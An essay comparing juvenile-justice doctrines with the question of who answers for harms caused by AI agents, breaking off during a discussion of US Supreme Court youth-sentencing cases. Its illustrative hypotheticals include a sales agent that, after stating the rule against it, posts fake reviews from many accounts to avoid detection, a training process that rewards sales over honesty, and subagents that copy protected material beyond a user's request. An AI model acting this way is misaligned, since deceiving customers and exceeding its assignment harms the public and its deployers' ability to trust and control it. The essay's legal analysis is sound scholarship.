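# What juvenile justice suggests about responsibility for AI agents

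## How does the law treat a child who does harm?

Juvenile justice is the part of the law that deals with children and adolescents who do things that would be crimes if an adult did them. In most of the United States, it covers people under eighteen. Any theory of responsibility has difficulty with a fourteen-year-old, who acts on purpose, sometimes cunningly, but has less judgment than an adult and lives under someone else's charge. Courts and legislatures have spent centuries working out how to treat such children. AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal through several steps and act on the world with little supervision, now raise a similar difficulty. Nobody dictates their every move, their judgment is uneven, and other people decide where they work and what they may access. Whether juvenile law can help with AI agents depends on why its rules exist.

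### Three questions about any harm

Suppose a ten-year-old sets fire to a neighbour's shed. The first question is whether the boy deserves blame, and how much. Lawyers call this culpability, and it depends on what he understood and meant to do. The second is who pays for the shed. This is a question of liability, a legal duty to pay for harm or bear a penalty, and the neighbour's loss is the same whether the boy was malicious or only playing. The third is how to prevent another fire, which may depend more on where his parents keep the matches than on anything in the boy's mind.

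When a child does harm, people often confuse whether to punish him, who should pay for the damage, and how to prevent it from happening again. Suppose a boy burns down someone's shed with matches. His age is a fair reason not to punish him, but it doesn't settle who should pay for a new shed. If his father pays, that doesn't mean the father is guilty of arson. And even if everyone agrees that nobody was to blame, the boy could start another fire if the matches are still within his reach.

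Older lawyers distinguished blame from prevention. In his *Commentaries*, an eighteenth-century treatise that became a standard authority in England and America, the English jurist Blackstone held that the insane could not answer for their crimes and therefore should not be at liberty without proper control. He thought punishment itself was mainly preventive. It could reform the offender, disable him by death, exile or prison, or frighten others, and the method ought to fit the purpose and go no further.

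### Four devices

The oldest device in juvenile law is a threshold of capacity, the minimum understanding and self-control a person must have before the law holds them responsible. A child below it bears no criminal blame, however bad the result. Blackstone traced every excuse in criminal law to a defect of will. He classed childhood as a defect of understanding, because a person who cannot discern what he is doing is not really choosing it. Legislators can set the threshold at a fixed age, or courts can assess the particular child. Doli incapax, the presumption that a child under a certain age could not understand that the act was seriously wrong, combines the two approaches.

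A child who meets the threshold for capacity may still deserve less blame than an adult who did the same thing. Mitigation is a reason to blame or punish someone less without excusing the act altogether. Unlike capacity, which the law treats as a yes-or-no matter, mitigation comes in degrees. According to Blackstone, Roman law could punish children between ten and a half and fourteen if they were capable of mischief, but with many mitigations and not with the law's full rigour. The best-known examples in modern America are the Supreme Court's limits on the harshest sentences for offenders under eighteen.

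Most legal systems also send young offenders to a separate court, or at least a separate procedure, that aims at correction. The U.S. Supreme Court set out the American theory in *Kent v. United States* (1966). Under that theory, the proceedings count as civil, and the judge determines what the child and society need. The aim is to guide and rehabilitate the child and protect the public, while guilt and punishment are left to the criminal courts. Officials can also divert a case, which keeps it out of formal proceedings entirely. Of the three questions, this separate treatment mostly addresses the one about prevention.

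The remaining device is to make the guardian pay, meaning a parent or other person whom the law charges with the child's care and supervision. Some guardians are liable because they were careless themselves, and others merely because of their relationship to the child, under rules that vary widely from place to place. Either way, the victim can sue someone with money, and the adult best placed to prevent the harm has a reason to do so. The guardian's liability doesn't settle what the child deserves, since a mother can be liable for harm done by a blameless five-year-old.

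### A short history of juvenile courts

English common law, the judge-made law that the American states inherited, set thresholds at seven and fourteen. Blackstone explained that a child under seven could not be guilty of a felony, while a young person of fourteen or over faced capital charges like anyone else. Between those ages the court presumed incapacity, but a prosecutor could overcome the presumption with strong evidence that the child knew good from evil. The child's understanding mattered more than his exact age, since one boy of eleven might have as much cunning as another of fourteen. Blackstone records the hanging of an eight-year-old for burning two barns. He also describes a boy of ten whom all the judges thought fit for execution, partly because sparing him might spread the notion that children could kill with impunity. That reason concerns prevention rather than what the boy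 deserved.

OJJDP's *Juvenile Justice* (1999), a history from the US Justice Department's juvenile justice office, traces the slow change in opinion to sixteenth-century European educational reformers, who taught people to see children as unfinished persons rather than miniature adults. By 1825 American reformers were pressing to separate young offenders from adult ones. Most major cities soon had institutions for juveniles, and by mid-century critics were denouncing abuses inside them. Around the same time, John Augustus tried a milder approach, bailing nineteen boys aged seven to fifteen and reporting on them to the court every month. After five or six months he brought twelve of them back before a judge, who was surprised at how well they had turned out. Juvenile probation grew from experiments like this.

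In 1899 Illinois created the first American juvenile court, in Cook County, under the doctrine of *parens patriae*, which treats the state as a parent. As Justice Abe Fortas recounted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *In re Gault* (1967), the founders were appalled that children were given long prison sentences and jailed with hardened criminals. They wanted judges to ask what the child was, how he had become that way, and what would save him, instead of whether he was guilty. By 1925, according to the Office of Juvenile Justice and Delinquency Prevention (OJJDP), all but two states had juvenile courts, probation services or both. These courts chose which cases to take, considered much more than the offence, and often operated without lawyers. Treatment lasted until the child was "cured" or turned twenty-one.

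This gave judges a great deal of power on the basis of good intentions, and in the 1960s the Supreme Court began to examine how they were using it. Morris Kent was sixteen and on probation when police in Washington arrested him in 1961 on suspicion of housebreaking, robbery and rape. His lawyer asked the juvenile court for a hearing on whether it would keep the case, asked to see its staff's file on him, and offered to prove that treatment could rehabilitate him. The judge did not rule on any of this and transferred Kent to adult court without holding a hearing or giving reasons. A jury there found him not guilty of rape by reason of insanity but convicted him of housebreaking and robbery. He was sentenced to thirty to ninety years, whereas the juvenile court could have held him for about five.

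The U.S. Supreme Court found the transfer invalid. Before sending a child to adult court, a juvenile court must hold a hearing, let the child's lawyer see the records, and state reasons that a higher court can review. Fortas, who also wrote this opinion, worried more broadly that children might be getting "the worst of both worlds", with neither an adult's legal protections nor the care that was supposed to replace them.

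The Supreme Court decided *Kent* largely on a District of Columbia statute, but it decided *Gault* a year later on the Constitution, so that ruling applied in every state. A neighbour in Arizona had complained of a lewd telephone call. The sheriff picked up Gerald Gault, who was fifteen, while his parents were at work, and left no notice at the house. The formal petition alleged only that he was a delinquent minor, and his family did not see it for two months. At the first hearing nobody took an oath or kept a record. The neighbour never appeared, the judge never spoke to her, and those present later disagreed about what the boy had admitted. The judge committed him to the State Industrial School until he turned twenty-one, a term of up to six years. An adult would have faced a fine of five to fifty dollars or at most two months in jail for the same offence.

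The U.S. Supreme Court held that a child who may lose his liberty in this way must have timely written notice of the specific charges, a lawyer (at public expense if the family cannot pay), the right to stay silent, and the chance to cross-examine witnesses under oath. Arizona had argued that informality benefited the child. Fortas found little evidence of that benefit, and wrote that unchecked discretion, however kind the motive, is "frequently a poor substitute for principle and procedure". About a third of juvenile judges had no probation or social work staff. In Washington, roughly 66 percent of the sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds whom the police youth division referred to the court in fiscal 1966 had been there before. These figures weaken the claim that withholding rights helped to rehabilitate children, though they do not show that informality causes crime, and Fortas did not claim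 that they did. He also cited two sociologists, Wheeler and Cottrell, who thought that a lax and friendly hearing followed by stern discipline could leave a child feeling tricked and less willing to cooperate with anyone trying to help.

*Gault* left the correctional aim in place and did not address the stage at which a judge decides what to do with a delinquent child. The pressure on that aim came from legislatures. The National Institute of Corrections' *Historical Perspective* calls the 1980s and 1990s the "Tough on Crime Era" and links it to a rise in juvenile crime and to harsher treatment of adults in the same years. OJJDP is more sceptical about the 1980s increase, which it says the public substantially misperceived. By its count, 47 states and the District of Columbia made their juvenile systems more punitive between 1992 and 1997. Forty-five states made it easier to move a young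 defendant into adult court, and 47 loosened the confidentiality of juvenile records and hearings. The Sentencing Project's *Youth Justice By The Numbers* (2025) reports that youth arrests peaked in 1995, so legislatures were still tightening the law after arrests had begun to fall.

America still has separate courts for young people, and OJJDP's *Juvenile Offenders and Victims* (2014) described them as guided by their own philosophy of individualized justice and the child's best interests. One history from the Office of Justice Programs, a branch of the Justice Department, concludes that within a century America embraced and then largely rejected a separate legal system for the young, which now seems too strong. The number of young people in juvenile facilities, adult prisons and adult jails fell from 120,200 in 2000 to 31,800 in 2023, according to The Sentencing Project. Gentler policy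 does not explain the whole decline, because arrests have also fallen by more than 75 percent from their peak. But the Annie E. Casey Foundation's *What Juvenile Justice Data Reveal* describes systems that came to rely less on incarceration and more on diversion and rehabilitation over those years.

The move away from punishment has been uneven. Several indicators rose again in 2022 and 2023, which the Casey Foundation regards as an interruption of the long decline. According to the R Street Institute's *The Juvenile Justice Vibe Shift* (2026), in spring 2026 Maryland raised the age at which prosecutors can automatically charge most teenagers as adults to sixteen, and within weeks Mississippi lowered its own age to thirteen for some offences. Americans still disagree about what juvenile courts are for, so the courts do not offer a settled model for AI agents.

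### AI agents and the people behind them

An AI agent usually combines a language model, which produces text in response to text, with the means to act. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2025) compares a plain language model to a copilot and an agent to an autopilot. Given an open-ended goal, the agent makes a plan and carries it out with tools such as a web browser, a spreadsheet or a search engine. OpenAI's first agent, Operator, released in January 2025, ordered groceries and booked flights by typing and clicking much as a person would.

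Kolt borrows an example in which someone tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months, starting with $100,000. The instruction leaves nearly everything open, including which methods are off limits and when the agent should stop and ask. If the agent sells well for a while and then begins posting fake customer reviews, at least three parties have contributed to that outcome.

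The developer is the organisation that trains an AI model and shapes its dispositions. Training adjusts a vast number of numerical values inside the model, first so that it predicts text well, and then so that it favours answers and actions that human or automated graders score highly. This produces tendencies rather than written rules that someone could check, and even the developer may not know how the model will act in an unfamiliar situation. If the grading rewarded sales without measuring honesty, the fake reviews may have originated in training.

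The deployer is the organisation that puts an AI agent to work and chooses its task, permissions and safeguards. Deployment settings include standing instructions, the accounts and tools the agent can use, a spending limit, and a list of actions that need a person's approval. These settings don't change the model's tendencies, but they do affect what those tendencies can lead to. For example, an agent that has no way to post reviews won't post fake ones, however it was trained.

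The user is the person who gives an AI agent its specific instructions. These can be careful, careless or dishonest, and an impossible sales target with no mention of honesty may push a badly trained agent toward cheating. The roles can overlap, so what matters is who made each choice. One company can be both developer and deployer, and someone who sets up an agent at home for private use is both deployer and user.

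Such an agent is partially autonomous, meaning that people set its assignment and limits and it chooses the steps. Autonomy comes in degrees. An agent that needs approval for every purchase has little, and one that reports back once a month has a lot. Autonomy here refers only to how much people leave to the machine, so even a highly autonomous agent may not understand right and wrong or be able to deserve blame.

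### When a legal analogy holds

Juvenile justice was built on a doubtful analogy. The phrase *parens patriae* came from the chancery courts, where it described the state's power to protect a child's person and property. Reformers applied it to children accused of offences. Fortas could find no trace of the doctrine in the history of criminal law, where a child on trial had once had the same procedural rights as an adult. In both settings the state did act in a parent's place. But relaxed procedure made sense only as long as the proceeding really was protective, and that reason no longer applied once the hearing could end in six years of confinement.

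A rule of juvenile law carries over to AI agents only if the reasons behind it hold for them too. The common law excused small children because they lacked understanding, and it used age as a rough sign of that. A model's release date is no sign of how much it understands, so being three months old is not a reason to excuse it. A rule can also carry over when the two cases look very different. A company running sales software does not resemble a parent, but if guardians answer for children because they were in a position to control them, whoever sets an agent's permissions may well be answerable for the agent for the same reason. Where a rule has several reasons behind it, part of it may carry over. Juvenile courts try to correct children both for the children's own sake and for everyone else's safety, and the second reason could apply to an AI agent even if the first does not.

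## When can a child answer for an act at all, and could an AI agent?

The simplest threshold of capacity is a minimum age, below which prosecutors cannot charge a child with a crime. In recent years legislators have both raised and lowered it. According to *The minimum age of criminal responsibility in Australia*, a guide from the Australian Institute of Family Studies, the minimum was ten in every Australian jurisdiction between November 2000 and October 2022. Several have since changed it. The table gives the position in late 2026 in four of them, with England and Sweden for comparison.

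| Jurisdiction | Minimum age | Exceptions and presumptions | Latest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Capital Territory | 14 | 12 for murder, sexual assault and some other serious offences, with a presumption of incapacity | Up from 12 in July 2025 |
| Victoria | 12 | Presumption of incapacity at 12 and 13 | Up from 10 in September 2025 |
| Northern Territory | 10 | Presumption of incapacity from 10 to 13 | Down from 12 in October 2024 |
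| New South Wales | 10 | Presumption of incapacity from 10 to 13 | Presumption written into statute in March 2026 |
| England | 10 | None | Presumption abolished in 1998 |
| Sweden | 15 | 14 for particularly serious crimes | Temporary exception from September 2026 |

Sweden lowered its age of criminal responsibility to fourteen because gangs there recruit ever younger children for violent crimes. New findings about fourteen-year-olds had little to do with it. The justice minister said that more than fifty children under fifteen faced court in 2025 on suspicion of murder or attempted murder, according to Daily Maverick's *Sweden drops plan to lower age of criminal responsibility to 13* (2026). CTV News' *Swedish parliament cuts age of criminal responsibility to 14* reports that the government wanted thirteen, but most of the 126 bodies the government consulted opposed that, including the police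 and prison service, and parliament settled on fourteen by 281 votes to 66. The children's charity Erikshjälpen objects in *14-year-olds can now be sentenced to prison in Sweden* (2026) that early intervention prevents more crime than punishment does, an argument that, like the government's, depends little on what a fourteen-year-old can understand.

The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which monitors the main children's rights treaty, did base its argument on what children can understand. In its General Comment No. 24 (2019), which is non-binding guidance, it called its earlier recommended minimum age of twelve too low and asked for at least fourteen. *Australian and international approaches to youth justice*, from Australia's national health statistics agency (AIHW), gives the reason that the capacity for abstract reasoning is still developing at twelve and thirteen. The Committee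 also doubted that children so young could follow a criminal trial. It urged governments to drop lower ages for serious offences, arguing that such exceptions respond to public pressure and not to how children develop. Sweden and the Australian Capital Territory both now have such exceptions.

A minimum age also keeps children away from police cells and courts, which may harm them. AIFS cites research that the earlier a child enters the youth justice system, the longer the involvement tends to last. That reason does not apply to an AI agent. The reason about understanding might apply, but age is a usable proxy for understanding only because children acquire their abilities in a broadly similar order. An AI agent can draft a sound contract and then fail at something most ten-year-olds manage, so no single number could measure its understanding. Any lessons from the law of capacity are more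 likely to come from cases in which a court has to examine a particular child.

### What the prosecution must prove

For children between the minimum age and fourteen, Australian courts apply the presumption of doli incapax. The leading case is the High Court of Australia's *RP v The Queen* (2016). A boy known as RP was about eleven and a half when he twice sexually assaulted his six-year-old brother. Nobody disputed the facts, so the only issue at trial was whether RP had understood what he was doing. The judge decided that he had and sent him to prison.

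The High Court began with the burden of proof, which rests on the prosecution. A court assumes that a child of this age is incapable of crime unless the prosecution proves beyond reasonable doubt that he knew his conduct was seriously wrong. The prosecution must also prove every ordinary element of the offence. "Wrong" here means morally wrong, not forbidden by law, and it is not enough that the child knew the act was naughty.

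The prosecution cannot rely on the act alone to prove that a child knew it was wrong, however obviously wrong it was. An adult who did what RP did would have known it was wrong, because adults generally know such things. The presumption exists because a court may not assume the same of children. Inferring the knowledge from the act would make that assumption anyway, and the presumption would have no effect.

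Prosecutors may, however, rely on the circumstances. The trial judge had noted that RP used force, covered his brother's mouth, saw his distress, stopped when an adult came home, and told him to say nothing. The High Court did not accept this as proof of a guilty conscience. Even very young children hide things they know to be naughty, so the secrecy did not show that RP knew his act was seriously wrong. The judges also would not assume that a boy of eleven who sees a younger sibling's distress understands that hurting him is seriously wrong. Justice Gageler, who wrote separately, accepted that RP knew he would be punished if anyone found out, but still had a reasonable doubt about whether RP understood that the act was wrong.

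The prosecution lacked evidence about the boy. Tests at seventeen and eighteen had put his intelligence near the borderline of disability, and a psychologist thought he might have been abused himself. Yet the prosecution did not call his father or anyone else who had raised him, and it offered no evidence about how he was doing at school at eleven. The High Court quashed the convictions.

The judges also rejected the idea that understanding simply grows with age. Some ten-year-olds have it, while some children of nearly fourteen do not. Understanding also varies by offence, as a child who owns toys will grasp theft sooner than forgery or fare evasion.

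The ruling seems to have had large effects. The conviction rate fell from 76 per cent in 2015–16 to 16 per cent in 2022–23, while some states with the presumption in legislation saw no similar decline, according to the NSW Government's press release *Minns Labor Government to strengthen doli incapax test*. The figures do not show how many of the acquitted children had understood that their acts were wrong. But the government was worried enough to order a review, and the Law Society of NSW's *Youth justice reforms* (2026) sets out the statute that followed. The prosecution's burden is unchanged, and a court still may not infer knowledge merely from the act. Judges must now consider the conduct, its circumstances and, where known, the child's development and upbringing. They may also find that the conduct and circumstances together are enough to prove knowledge, even without evidence of the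 child's development or in spite of it. Planning and steps to avoid detection count as relevant circumstances. A judge could more easily have convicted RP under these rules.

### England gives the presumption up

England went further and abolished the presumption. A lower court first declared it obsolete in *C v Director of Public Prosecutions*, the case of a twelve-year-old who had tried to steal a motorcycle. The House of Lords, then the highest court, restored it in 1995 and said that only Parliament could abolish it. Parliament did so in section 34 of the Crime and Disorder Act 1998. Some lawyers thought a child could still raise his own lack of understanding as a defence, but the House of Lords ruled that out in 2009. A ten-year-old in England now faces the same test of capacity as an adult, though usually in a youth court.

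Supporters of abolition thought it absurd, after a century of compulsory schooling, to presume that a twelve-year-old does not know stealing is wrong. They also had an older argument from the criminal lawyer Glanville Williams, whom the High Court of Australia quotes. Williams pointed out in 1954 that the presumption gives the most protection to children with the worst moral education, and so keeps correction from those who most need it.

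This is a good objection if conviction is a form of help. The High Court of Australia replied by pointing to the consequences for RP, who faced conviction for an offence with a maximum sentence of twenty-five years and a place on a register of child sex offenders. When those are the consequences, it is reasonable to ask first whether the child understood. Williams's argument also assumes that only a criminal conviction can get such a child help, although welfare services can step in without one. Similarly, a deployer can withdraw an AI agent's permissions to stop it from repeating a harm without first deciding that the agent deserves blame.

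### An AI agent that can state the rule it breaks

Suppose the sales agent from Kolt's example is under pressure to reach its target. It writes in its working notes that the website forbids fake reviews because they deceive customers, then posts forty of them from different accounts. The agent has stated the rule and the reason for it, but we can still ask, as the High Court did about RP, whether it understood that the act was wrong.

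By the High Court's reasoning, the different accounts prove little, because they suggest only that the agent's plan took detection into account, and RP's did as well. The written note looks like better evidence, but it seems weaker than a child's answers in a police interview, which can prove that he had the necessary knowledge. Courts trust a child's words partly because they come from his own experience. A boy who says that stealing hurts people has probably lost something of his own. A language model learned to produce such sentences from a large amount of human writing, and it could produce this one whether or not the thought influenced what it did next.

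Some philosophers take that influence to be the mark of a responsible agent. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that people are responsible for an act when it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. They divide responsiveness into two parts. Receptivity is the ability to recognise reasons, including moral ones, in a pattern that makes sense to others. Reactivity is the ability to act on them. They require a good deal of receptivity but only a little reactivity, because a stricter requirement would mean that nobody could be blamed for giving in to temptation. It is enough that the same process would, in some circumstances, lead the person to act on a good reason to do otherwise.

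On this account, breaking a rule that one has just stated does not prove incapacity, since weak-willed adults often do it. The evidence is what the agent does across many cases. A tester could keep the sales target and the chance of detection fixed, change only whether customers would suffer, and see whether the agent's behaviour changed. This test is easier to run on an AI agent than on a child, because the tester can repeat the same situation thousands of times with small changes. An agent that cheated less as the harm grew worse, in settings unlike those of its training, could fairly be called receptive to moral reasons. Having learned this from rewards and corrections would not count against it, because children learn in much the same way.

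One serious reply is that behaviour of this kind may depend on how a situation is worded and not on the reasons in it, so that a harmless change of phrasing alters the result. More testing could settle that for a given agent. A second serious reply is harder to test. Osmani (2020) argues in *The Complexity of Criminal Liability of AI Systems* that it is inappropriate to hold an AI system criminally accountable, because it has no consciousness and so is not aware of what its actions bring about. Fischer and Ravizza do not make consciousness the test, but they do require that the process be the agent's own, which for them means that the person has come to see himself as a fair target for other people's anger and praise. Children acquire that view of themselves over years of being scolded and forgiven. It is not clear what would count as an AI agent acquiring it, other than the agent producing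 more sentences of the kind already in doubt.

Capacity requires understanding as well as intent. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay think that lawyers worry too much about inner life, since courts infer intent from conduct and circumstances and convict corporations, which have no minds. They are right about the courts, but RP had intent in any sense they need. He acted on purpose and tried to avoid discovery, and the High Court still acquitted him because intent does not establish understanding. Gervais and Nay would treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for certain legal purposes, but they would attribute it to the people behind the agent rather than blame the machine.

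The burden of proof therefore matters. The law presumes that children lack capacity partly to spare them harsh punishment they may not deserve, which is hardly a concern for software. The reason to presume the same of AI agents is different: if a court wrongly found that an agent had capacity, the developer and deployer could shift blame to something that cannot pay or go to prison. An agent's ability to recite a rule is not nearly enough evidence of capacity to justify that risk.

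### Killer robots and child soldiers

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that even when a machine is not to blame for what it did, it is sometimes unfair to blame whoever made or used it. He imagined an autonomous military aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled their surrender. No human ordered the attack, and the aircraft had its own military reasons for it. His argument runs roughly as follows.

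1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers cannot fairly answer for this attack. Acting in ways they did not predict is part of what makes the weapon autonomous, and they may have warned the military about it.
3. The commanding officer cannot fairly answer either, because the officer sent the weapon into battle but did not choose its targets.
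4. The weapon cannot answer for itself, because holding someone responsible involves being able to punish them, and a machine cannot suffer.
5. Nobody else is a plausible candidate, so it is wrong to send such weapons to war.

Sparrow used child soldiers to show that a weapon could act too independently for others to take all the blame, yet still be unable to take it itself. A ten-year-old boy with a rifle chooses whom to shoot, and his commander does not control each shot, but the boy understands too little to bear full responsibility for the killing. The example answers the objection that a weapon independent enough to free the officer from blame must be able to take the blame itself, and that any other weapon is just a complicated bomb. Sparrow also compared blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care.

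The comparison shows that the middle ground exists, but it gives less support to the idea that nobody is to blame in such cases. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of conscripting and enlisting children under fifteen and using them in fighting. Putting children into battle was itself the crime, so the court did not need to decide who was responsible for each shot a child had fired. Someone who deploys an unpredictable weapon may likewise deserve blame for the decision to deploy it. Sparrow could correctly answer that this is blame for the recruiting, not for the particular deaths. Whether that matters depends on whether we accept his first premise, that someone must be responsible for the deaths themselves.

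Andreas Matthias had already made the wider point about learning machines in general in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People normally blame a machine's maker or operator because that person knows what the machine will do and controls it. But a machine that learns while it works changes its own rules of behaviour. According to Mukherjee and Chang's *Operational Agency* (2026), Matthias held that neither the maker nor the operator can then foresee, even in principle, what it will do. He concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept a responsibility gap, in which neither the machine nor any human seems fairly to blame for a harm.

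Many of today's AI agents do not retrain themselves while they work, so Matthias's reasoning does not fit them exactly. They are still hard to predict, because nobody fully understands the tendencies they acquired in training and users give them open-ended goals. But people can be to blame for a result they did not predict in detail. If a dog has bitten three visitors, its owner is reckless to leave the gate open, knowing that it will probably bite someone else, even without knowing whom. A deployer who has seen an agent cheat in testing has similar reason to expect that it will cheat again. This reply closes much of the responsibility gap, but not for kinds of harm that nobody had reason to expect.

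Other philosophers have questioned whether the machine acts alone. Sven Nyholm, in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), describes self-driving cars and military robots as junior partners in a collaboration that humans start, supervise and can stop, which leaves the humans responsible. This account works well for an agent that asks for approval before each purchase. But the growing appeal of AI agents is largely that people don't have to supervise them, and the account works less well for an agent that reports back monthly.

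Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller took a different view in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). They accepted that nobody will be to blame for some deaths and denied that this is always a scandal. Engineers build bridges to a standard of reliability that society has judged acceptable. If a well-built bridge collapses and kills people in a storm worse than it was designed for, nobody did wrong. The argument is persuasive for bridges because engineers can say how often bridges fail and under what load. It would be persuasive for AI agents if someone had set a comparable standard and could show that a particular agent met it. Until then, when a company calls a harm an unavoidable accident, others have no such standard to check the claim against.

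Mukherjee and Chang think the gap is partly a problem of evidence. They propose that courts examine an AI system's goals, predictions and safeguards for signs of the human choices that shaped it. If an agent was rewarded only for sales, with no check on honesty, a court would look to whoever set up the rewards. This could help a court find fault that was hard to see in a complicated system, but if everyone took reasonable care, there would be no fault to find.

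### Looking through the child to the adult

When an adult deliberately uses a child to commit a crime, the difficulty mostly disappears. Under the rule of innocent agency, someone who commits a crime by using a person who lacks criminal capacity counts as having committed it personally. In the English case of *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave a nurse a bottle of laudanum, a form of opium, and said it was medicine. The nurse put it on the mantelpiece. Some days later the nurse's five-year-old son gave the baby a dose, and the baby died. The judges held the mother guilty of murder, as if she had given the poison herself, even though she had never planned for the boy to be involved.

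The Model Penal Code, an influential American model for criminal statutes, set out the rule in 1962. It covers anyone who, with the state of mind the crime requires, causes "an innocent or irresponsible person" to carry out the conduct. If the child does have capacity, the adult is still guilty, but as an accomplice to the child's crime. A gang leader who sends a thirteen-year-old boy to shoot a rival is therefore guilty whatever the boy understood.

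Some legislatures set harsher penalties for people who use a child to commit a crime. Under US federal law, an adult who intentionally uses someone under eighteen in a crime of violence faces up to twice the normal maximum sentence, and a similar rule applies to drug offences. In 2023, Sweden made it a separate crime to involve a minor in criminal activity. These laws protect children from recruitment, a purpose that does not extend to AI agents. They also discourage adults from trying to avoid punishment by using someone whom the courts will treat leniently, and that purpose could extend to a person who uses an AI agent to steal.

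The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy applied innocent agency to AI in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010). In his first model, the machine is treated like a small child and the guilty person is whoever used it, such as a programmer who writes software to make a factory robot burn the factory down at night, or an owner who orders a household robot to attack visitors. This model fits AI agents well because it doesn't require a theory of what the machine understands. The user is still guilty even if the machine chooses its own steps, just as the mother was still guilty even though the boy played an unexpected part in the poisoning.

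Hallevy did not think the model covered a machine that commits an offence nobody planned. Under his second model, which addresses that case, programmers or users answer for an offence they did not intend if it was a natural and probable consequence of their actions and a reasonable person would have foreseen it. Under his third model, the machine itself would be guilty. Osmani explains that Hallevy believes existing criminal law could accommodate a machine that imitates the human mind. Osmani's objection about consciousness applies fully here, and so does the High Court's distinction between acting on purpose and understanding that the act is wrong. Whether such a machine should also be a legal person is a separate question.

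Mukherjee and Chang give an example in which innocent agency fails. A user lawfully asks an AI agent for a comprehensive report on market trends. The agent creates smaller agents, which copy huge amounts of protected material from other companies. In *R v Michael*, the mother intended murder, and the court could connect that intention to the death no matter who had handled the bottle. Here, the user intended to get a report, the developer may have intended a useful product, and the deployer may have intended a profitable service. A court that looks past the agent to these people will find no criminal purpose. It may find carelessness, but most serious crimes require more than that, and a prosecutor cannot use innocent agency to make up for the missing intent.

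## Why is an adolescent blamed less than an adult, and do the reasons apply to AI agents?

Most teenagers who commit crimes would pass any test of capacity. A sixteen-year-old who robs a stranger knows that robbery is seriously wrong, and the law does not presume otherwise at his age. Courts still commonly punish him less than a man of thirty. The psychologist Laurence Steinberg and the law professor Elizabeth Scott gave an influential explanation in *Less Guilty by Reason of Adolescence* (2003), an article against executing people for crimes they committed before eighteen. They argued that a young offender is responsible for his crime but less culpable than an adult who did the same thing. They thought public debate had wrongly treated full adult punishment and no punishment as the only choices.

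Steinberg and Scott argued that a typical adolescent has a claim to leniency on all three grounds for which criminal law already blames some adults less. The first is that mental illness or extreme distress may have impaired the person's judgment. The second is that the person may have faced threats or provocation that an ordinary person might not have withstood. The third is that the crime may have been out of character, as when someone with a long record of steady work and good citizenship offends once.

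Steinberg and Scott illustrated poor judgment with a boy who is out with friends when one of them suggests robbing a passer-by for beer money. He has mixed feelings but goes along. An adult might have thought of a way out, but the boy has little experience of such situations and only a moment to decide. He assumes that refusing will cost him his standing with his friends, arrest seems unlikely, and the robbery has some appeal as an adventure. Away from his friends and with time to think, the same boy might reason about robbery as well as an adult. But good judgment also requires resisting peers, taking risks seriously, thinking about the future and controlling impulses. They called these abilities psychosocial maturity and cited research suggesting that they keep developing through the teenage years.

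Outside pressure can reduce blame in law if an ordinary person might also have given in to it. Steinberg and Scott argued that a fourteen-year-old should be compared with an ordinary fourteen-year-old, who gives in to less pressure than an adult would. Minors also have less freedom than adults to leave a setting that encourages crime.

The argument about character is that, for most teenagers, a crime is poor evidence of the person they will become. Criminal law tends to assume that a bad act reflects a bad character, yet most delinquents stop offending as they grow up. Steinberg and Scott relied here on the psychologist Terrie Moffitt, who distinguished the many young people who offend only in adolescence from a small group who start in childhood and continue as adults.

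A thirty-year-old who is just as impulsive and easily led as an adolescent presents a difficulty. Steinberg and Scott would not reduce his blame, because in an adult such traits are unlikely to pass and are often part of who he is. This answer relies heavily on the argument about character, since if poor judgment reduced blame by itself, it should reduce the impulsive adult's blame too. They accept that it does so for adults with intellectual disabilities, whose condition is also lasting, so it is not entirely clear why they treat the two adults differently.

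### Five Supreme Court cases

Christopher Simmons was seventeen when he and a younger friend broke into a woman's home, tied her up and threw her from a bridge into a river. He had told friends that they could get away with it because they were minors. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the Constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishments forbids executing anyone for a crime committed before eighteen. In his opinion, Justice Anthony Kennedy cited Steinberg and Scott and gave much the same three reasons. He added that even expert psychologists find it hard to tell a youth whose crime reflects passing immaturity from the rare one who is beyond reform.

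Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, dissenting, accepted that adolescents as a class are less mature than adults, but denied that this was true of every seventeen-year-old murderer. She thought juries could weigh each defendant's youth. Justice Antonin Scalia saw no national consensus against the penalty and accused the majority of imposing its own morals. He also pointed out that the American Psychological Association had earlier argued that adolescents were mature enough to decide on an abortion without their parents, but now told the Court that they lacked mature judgment.

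Five years later the Court applied the same reasoning to prison sentences. Terrance Graham took part in an attempted restaurant robbery at sixteen and, while on probation, in a home invasion at seventeen. A Florida judge sentenced him to life without parole. *Graham v. Florida* (2010) forbids that sentence for juveniles who have not committed homicide and requires states to give them a meaningful chance to earn release by showing maturity and rehabilitation. Chief Justice John Roberts agreed that Graham's own sentence was too harsh but would have had courts judge such sentences case by case, since some juveniles commit terrible crimes short of murder. In dissent, Justice Clarence Thomas objected that 37 states allowed the sentence.

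*Miller v. Alabama* (2012) concerned two boys convicted of murders that took place when they were fourteen. One of them had not fired the gun. State law made life without parole mandatory for both. The Court held, five to four, that a judge must be able to consider an offender's youth before imposing that sentence. In dissent, Chief Justice John Roberts argued that the punishment was not unusual, since nearly 2,500 prisoners were serving it for murders they committed as minors. Justice Samuel Alito, also dissenting, objected that the majority's idea of a child would include a seventeen-and-a-half-year-old who bombed a crowded shopping mall.

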